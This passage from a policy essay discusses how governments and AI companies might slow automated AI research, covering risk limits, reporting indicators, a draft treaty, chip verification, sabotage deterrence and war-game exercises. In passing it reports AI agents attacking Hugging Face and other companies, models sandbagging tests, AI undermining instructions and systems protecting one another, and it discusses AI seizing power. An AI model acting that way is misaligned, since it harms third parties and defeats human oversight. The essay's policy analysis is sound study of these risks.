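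Lifland and colleagues think a limit on risk would be best if regulators could implement it well, because it would reward companies for choosing safer methods, even inefficient ones. But a 1% risk each month adds up to about 11% over a year. Assessors would also have to distinguish 1% from 2% for an event that has never happened, and two honest assessors could easily differ by more than that.

Counting compute is much easier, and Lifland and colleagues think the US government could order some form of pacing now with little preparation. They suggest starting with the simplest limit and moving to more demanding ones as auditors gain experience.

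### Indicators that companies could report

Any of these rules would work better if governments already knew how far automation had gone. In March 2026 Chan and colleagues proposed tracking indicators such as the share of research spending that goes to compute rather than staff, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems undermine their instructions. In September they urged governments to consider making companies report such indicators in a standard form.

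Several indicators together would be more informative than any one of them. If spending shifts from staff to compute, AI may be replacing researchers, or chips may have become more expensive. If researchers also spend less time on experiments while the number of experiments rises, automation becomes the more likely explanation. A government could then look at how quickly models are improving to see whether the extra experiments make a difference.

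Indicators that trigger restrictions also give companies a reason to keep the numbers low. Anthropic publishes the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. If a law limited that share, a company could have a person approve each project with one click and count it as human-led. It could also spread the work across subsidiaries or make a model underperform in tests. Spending figures are harder to disguise because they have to match what the company tells its auditors and suppliers.

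Regulators may therefore be wise to collect indicators for a while before attaching penalties to them. Companies would have less reason to distort the figures, and regulators would learn what normal variation looks like. But waiting for a perfect measure would be a mistake, because a government that starts collecting data after the pace has doubled will have no record of the earlier pace for comparison.

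Companies also worry, legitimately, that published figures could speed up other developers. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions. Confidential reports to a regulator would avoid that risk. The regulator could publish combined figures for the industry, but with so few leading companies, rivals might still work out some of the individual numbers.

### Rivals that may not join

Parekh reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed Amodei's first essay within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed and Washington dismissed it as a hoax. Endorsing the plan is easy, however, and the parts that would require the greatest sacrifices depend on everyone taking part. Amodei also notes that some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems and need government support.

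A company that slows down alone can lose ground quickly. Parekh notes Amodei's remark that six weeks is a long time when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since investors may have reacted to something else, but the rise does not suggest that they saw the measures as ruinous.

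Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do. Amodei rejects this kind of argument. He says stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His objection is weaker against modest measures than against a complete stop. A company with a two-month lead could wait longer than 14 days without falling behind, although it might not know how large its lead was.

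Lifland and colleagues argue that limits on US companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from the outputs of American models and may steal their algorithms. This would reduce the disadvantage to the United States of acting first but not remove it, because Chinese developers also make progress independently.

### Governments that could misuse the power

Compulsory limits would solve the problem of companies that refuse to join, but they would let a government decide who may improve AI and how fast. An administration could lengthen the wait for a company it disliked or approve a favoured company's safety case on weak evidence. Amodei's proposal would let a qualified agency extend the 60 to 90 days substantially, which would help in an emergency but could also be misused in this way.

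The four kinds of limit differ in how easily officials could abuse them. A rule that every leading company must reserve 70% of its compute for customers leaves little room for favouritism, because auditors can check the figure and a court can compare companies. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on risk is more vulnerable to malice and incompetence because it depends on subjective judgement. Judgement also makes a rule harder for companies to game, since an assessor can respond to tricks that its drafters did not foresee.

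A law could impose restrictions automatically when a company crosses fixed numerical thresholds, and let officials judge when to relax them, with published reasons and a right of appeal. A biased official could still hold a company back for too long, but could not single it out for the first restriction. The company would at least know in advance which measurements would stop it and what it would have to show before continuing.

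## Pauses, treaties and AI-assisted government: proposals and exercises

American limits on the pace of AI development would not bind a developer in China. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, a developer in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Proposals for gaining more time include slowdowns that countries can verify, threats of sabotage against anyone who races ahead, and ways for governments to respond much faster.

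### The employees' letter

A week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It soon had more than 1,200 signatures, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

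The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it does not ask for a pause. Its reason is that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and they do not yet have the means to slow down together. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter but wanted companies to start designing such tools without waiting for the government.

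People could sign a request for the option to slow AI development even if they disagreed about whether to use it. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI endorsed the request as a company, saying that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Sam Altman made a similar point about giving society time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Neither statement commits OpenAI to slowing down.

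Some critics doubt that anyone will slow down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa called a slowdown "literally impossible" in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. He also doubted that Anthropic was sincere when it called in June for the option of a pause, days after confidentially filing to sell shares. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged the AI companies to coordinate among themselves.

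Voters might support a slowdown. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. But at the end of 2025 fewer than 1% named technology as the country's top problem, so a politician might lose few votes by ignoring the 64%.

### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task), for decades if necessary. The United States and China would lead a coalition and bring in other countries with offers of security and access to AI, or with sanctions.

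The treaty would limit how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model:

- Above 10^24 operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer needs approval and accepts monitoring.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train freely.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the treaty would have banned it. The treaty would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 leading AI chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 chips would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

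These limits weaken as software improves. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, then after about four years a run below the lower limit could match one at today's upper limit. At the faster pace Chan and colleagues use, this would take two and a half years.

The treaty therefore bans research that would make general AI more capable. Enforcing this ban is probably the treaty's weakest point, because researchers can have ideas anywhere, without the buildings and power supply that a large data centre needs. Scher and colleagues reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

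That reply assumes people do the research. Automated researchers are trained models being run, and the treaty lets existing models keep running. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once AI can do much of AI development, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would require more intrusive inspections. They therefore want a halt before that point. Nine months after they published the draft, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development.

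### Checking chips and data centres

Neither side would keep to a treaty for long if it suspected the other of cheating. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two jobs. Inspectors have to confirm that known data centres are doing what their owners declare, and that nobody is hiding others. The report describes six methods, each of which could eventually provide meaningful evidence without the others:

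| Method | How it works | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of what they have run | Unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides read the data passing between chips | Engineers still have to develop and test them |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare measurements with what the declared work should need | Analysts can't yet do this reliably |
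| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Staff may be loyal to the cheater |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between staff accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each country spies on the other | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Countries could start using the last three methods with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the first three until engineers make substantial progress. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the engineers working on such technology as a small group.

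A pause is possible without better verification tools, but it would be more expensive. David (in Somerville) (2026), a LessWrong contributor, points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that countries wanting to stop training today would probably have to shut data centres down and use inspectors and satellites to confirm it. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. Spending money on verification now could greatly reduce the cost of a later agreement, even for a government that hopes never to sign one.

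Finding hidden chips is a separate problem. According to CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, large-scale smuggling already undermines US export controls, so some chips are in places regulators don't know about. Baker and colleagues also limit their methods to projects that use thousands of chips for months. A slower project on a few hundred chips might escape notice, and better software would make such a project more dangerous every year.

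### Plan A and the bargaining problem

In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) propose slowing AI development instead of halting it. In their scenario, Plan A, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Larsen told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the aim is to spread what would otherwise happen in a single year over perhaps a decade. Even so, the economy would roughly double every year, according to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox.

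The deal makes all AI research public, so dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. A company that can't keep a discovery secret gains little by rushing to make it. Other countries can also see whether research is speeding up, without depending on what a company chooses to disclose.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspection does not determine which country ends up stronger. Plan A offers China access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Washington is most likely to reject the deal over those terms, but Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. The objection is serious because the United States has the most to give up and its companies would have to slow down most. Leaders might still accept the loss if they feared an uncontrolled system more than an equal rival, but as of 2026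 neither government has shown that it does.

The United States and China have started with a smaller step. Amodei notes with approval that, during a state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that the two countries might be willing to make a wider range of commitments if they could check each other's compliance.

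### Amodei against Lifland

Amodei signed the employees' letter but still thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He fears authoritarian rivals, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He wants the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips.

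Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. Under this proposal, if China were determined to race regardless, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

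Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long safety work will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland doubts that researchers, even with AI helping them, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system. He therefore thinks the world needs many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead.

Domestic measures would gain much less time. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before new models may do AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two months. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout. These figures are rough because they are medians from a model whose makers admitted in November that its estimate of how much AI speeds up research had been too low.

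Amodei's own estimate creates a difficulty for him, because an extra year is twice the six months that Scher and colleagues estimate a complete American pause would provide. A partial slowdown would use up the American lead more gradually, and export controls may lengthen it, but two extra years would probably also require Chinese cooperation. Lifland's plan has a different weakness, because a pause shows good faith only if China interprets it that way, and Chinese companies could use the months of negotiation to catch up.

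### The case against slowing

Delaying advanced AI would delay any cures it could produce. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, a ten-year delay would mean about 6 million more deaths, and if it could prevent half, the delay would mean 300 million more.

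Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up benefits of AI, but they think even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies it. Counting only people alive today, a delay that results in 6 million deaths can be expected to save as many lives as it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points. If the delay results in 300 million deaths, it has to lower that chance by almost 4 points. People can therefore consistently support or oppose a delay, depending on how much good they think AI would do and how much safer they think the delay would make it. Estimates of both vary enormously. The treaty allows continued use of existing AI and research on narrow medical systems, which would reduce the loss.

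After a pause in training, AI might also improve more suddenly than it would have without one. Total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, so if factories kept making chips during a two-year pause, developers would return to about eleven times as much compute. Limiting chip production as well would reduce this danger, but it would cost the industry more.

Slowing AI development requires someone with the power to make others slow down. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a body that tracks chips and questions researchers could misuse that power, but they argue that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling the first superintelligence. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no single government could switch off a rival's data centres. This would protect countries from one another more than it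 would protect citizens from their own government.

Rivals could also gain ground by cheating or refusing to sign. The members' last resort under the treaty is to disrupt the offender's project themselves.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states may deter one another from racing to dominate AI, even without a treaty. They think a state that sees a rival close to dominance would rather sabotage the project than wait to lose. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and escalate to bombing data centres. If every state expected this, none would have much reason to race.

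Deterrence doesn't require a treaty, and a prepared cyberattack could begin within hours of an order. The weakest step is knowing when to give that order. Nuclear retaliation follows an obvious attack, but saboteurs have to act before the danger arrives, relying on evidence from spies. Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), arguing that states could miss real breakthroughs or react to imaginary ones.

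The evidence from Anthropic supports him. Even with the company's cooperation, METR could not say precisely how much research there had accelerated. A foreign intelligence agency would usually know less, and a software loop can speed up inside an existing data centre without any change visible by satellite.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose one in twenty suspicious projects is a real bid for dominance, and analysts raise the alarm about 80% of the real bids and 20% of the harmless projects. Then only about one alarm in six would be real. A state that attacked after every alarm would mostly hit ordinary research, and the victims might retaliate.

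Sabotage may also fail to stop the project. Developers can keep copies of a model elsewhere, and fear of attack gives them a reason to spread out and hide their work. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive military lead could tempt rivals to act pre-emptively. They want each country to clarify whether and how it would deter others from scaling up automated AI research.

Plan A combines threats with openness. The countries deliberately leave their computing power open to attack by one another, an arrangement that AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Public research and inspections make an attack on a harmless project less likely than if each country had to guess what the others were doing. Deterrence therefore seems more useful for enforcing an agreement than for replacing one.

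### Faster governments

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. AI tools might help officials work faster. In a British government trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's AI assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a working day. If every part of a year-long government response sped up by that much, the response would finish about three weeks earlier.

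Today's tools are far better, but much of the time in a response is spent waiting rather than writing. In the Medicare case, software that read the security inbox continuously could have saved about a day and a half, but it could not have shortened the four weeks OpenAI took to send the email. Software also can't shorten a public consultation or an election campaign without taking away time people need to form an opinion.

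Emergency plans could save more time, because they settle in advance who may decide and what they may order. Chan and colleagues recommend plans for mass job losses, international crises and loss of control over AI. They also suggest that governments, AI companies and data centre operators prepare ways to pause particular AI research tasks. A minister could then stop one dangerous experiment without shutting down hospital software running in the same data centre.

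Such a plan takes few resources to prepare, but at the present pace of AI progress it becomes outdated as quickly as a law does. Officials would have to revise it every few months and rehearse it with whoever is on duty.

### A one-month pause and a convention

Forethought has sketched a plan that combines a pause with faster government. Using technical benchmarks as a guide, experts would define a threshold for the start of an intelligence explosion, and a panel would decide when AI has crossed it. The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier development for one month at that point and to host a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital minds and anything else that had become urgent.

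A one-month pause would turn a gradual change into an event with a start date, which politicians find easier to act on. It would also give up less of the American lead over China than a long pause would. If Chinese models are about four months behind, as one index suggested in mid-2026, a month would use up a quarter of that lead.

But a month is very short for writing treaties. Governments took about three years to negotiate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and about twelve for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Forethought expects delegates to prepare much of the text beforehand, as drafters of constitutions often do, and to extend the convention if they need to. Forethought's earlier list, *Project Ideas* (2024), described a first round lasting a year, with 1,000 delegates divided among countries in proportion to population. A year would leave more time to agree but would be much harder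 to combine with a pause.

The panel also has to recognise the threshold in time. Anthropic took months to decide whether it had met its own threshold, with full access to its data. Forethought concedes that the plan would fail if an explosion took only days or weeks, and that ordinary politics might be enough in a slow one. A commenter on the note worried that governments could neglect the harms of gradual progress while waiting for an explosion that never came.

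### Relying on the systems under review

The convention would depend on AI to help delegates deliberate. Forethought wants the threshold to come late enough that AI can help well, but early enough that it is not yet likely to seize power. Nobody knows whether such a period exists. In 2026, OpenAI's agents could already break into other companies, while AI tools for government were still fairly basic.

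Whether using AI to govern AI is circular depends on the task. An official who asks a model to translate a treaty or sort letters from the public can check a sample of the results, and the model's developer has little at stake. But if the official asks whether the developer's next system is safe, the answer may be impossible for officials to check, and the developer has an interest in it. Tests at Berkeley and Santa Cruz also suggest that AI systems may protect one another.

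Governments can reduce this dependence by running a competitor's model on their own computers, using an older model whose weaknesses they know, and having people assess a random sample of the evidence without AI. None of these measures fully solves the problem, since models with similar training can share blind spots and an older model may not understand a newer one. The objection is therefore weak for paperwork but strong for safety evidence, which would accumulate fastest in an intelligence explosion.

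Automation could also make governments more dangerous. A leader who attempts a coup today needs soldiers and officials to obey, and some may refuse. Forethought warns that AI systems trained to follow certain people's orders might not refuse. It suggests letting opposition parties and allied countries audit the AI that governments and armies use. Chan and colleagues add that courts, legislatures and citizens need capable AI of their own, so that they can still restrain an executive with faster tools.

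### What role-playing exercises have found

Since nobody has governed an intelligence explosion, researchers ask people to act one out. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and AI companies, choose policies and research, and respond to the results, which facilitators present. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, describes what facilitators saw in 43 games over four years. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble maintaining them. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could abruptly change the course of a game.

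The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises for *AI 2027* and used others in preparing Plan A. Players take roles such as the US president, the head of a leading AI company and the AI systems themselves. Having someone play the AI lets the group play out cases where a system's aims differ from those of its developers, but that player is still a person guessing at the aims. The project used the exercises to develop scenarios rather than to measure how often each outcome occurs.

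RAND, an American research institute, has run exercises in which players act as senior US national security officials. In its *Robot Insurgency* scenario, they faced deadly cyberattacks without knowing whether a foreign state, terrorists or an AI system acting on its own was responsible. Much of their discussion was about identifying the attacker, because the right response to an enemy government is different from the right response to a runaway program. The same uncertainty later arose on a smaller scale in the Hugging Face attack, when days passed between Hugging Face's announcement of the attack and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible.

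Exercises are good at exposing missing steps. A team that wants to shut down a data centre may discover that nobody on it has the authority, or that nobody knows whom to call in Beijing. The AI Futures Project makes a similar case for writing policies out as detailed scenarios, because people who try to describe how a proposal would succeed often find it less likely to work than they thought.

Exercises can't show how likely an outcome is. The facilitators decide how fast AI improves and whether an attack succeeds, so a game in which races end badly partly reflects their assumptions. Players also know that nobody will die or lose an election, and people who volunteer for such games may worry about AI more than real ministers do. Because the forty-three games had similar rules, their results are not independent of one another.

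Governments also have to act on what they learn. In a 2019 exercise called Crimson Contagion, US officials rehearsed their response to a flu pandemic that began in China. They found shortages of medical supplies and confusion over which agency was in charge. Covid-19 arrived a few months later, before the government had fixed either problem.
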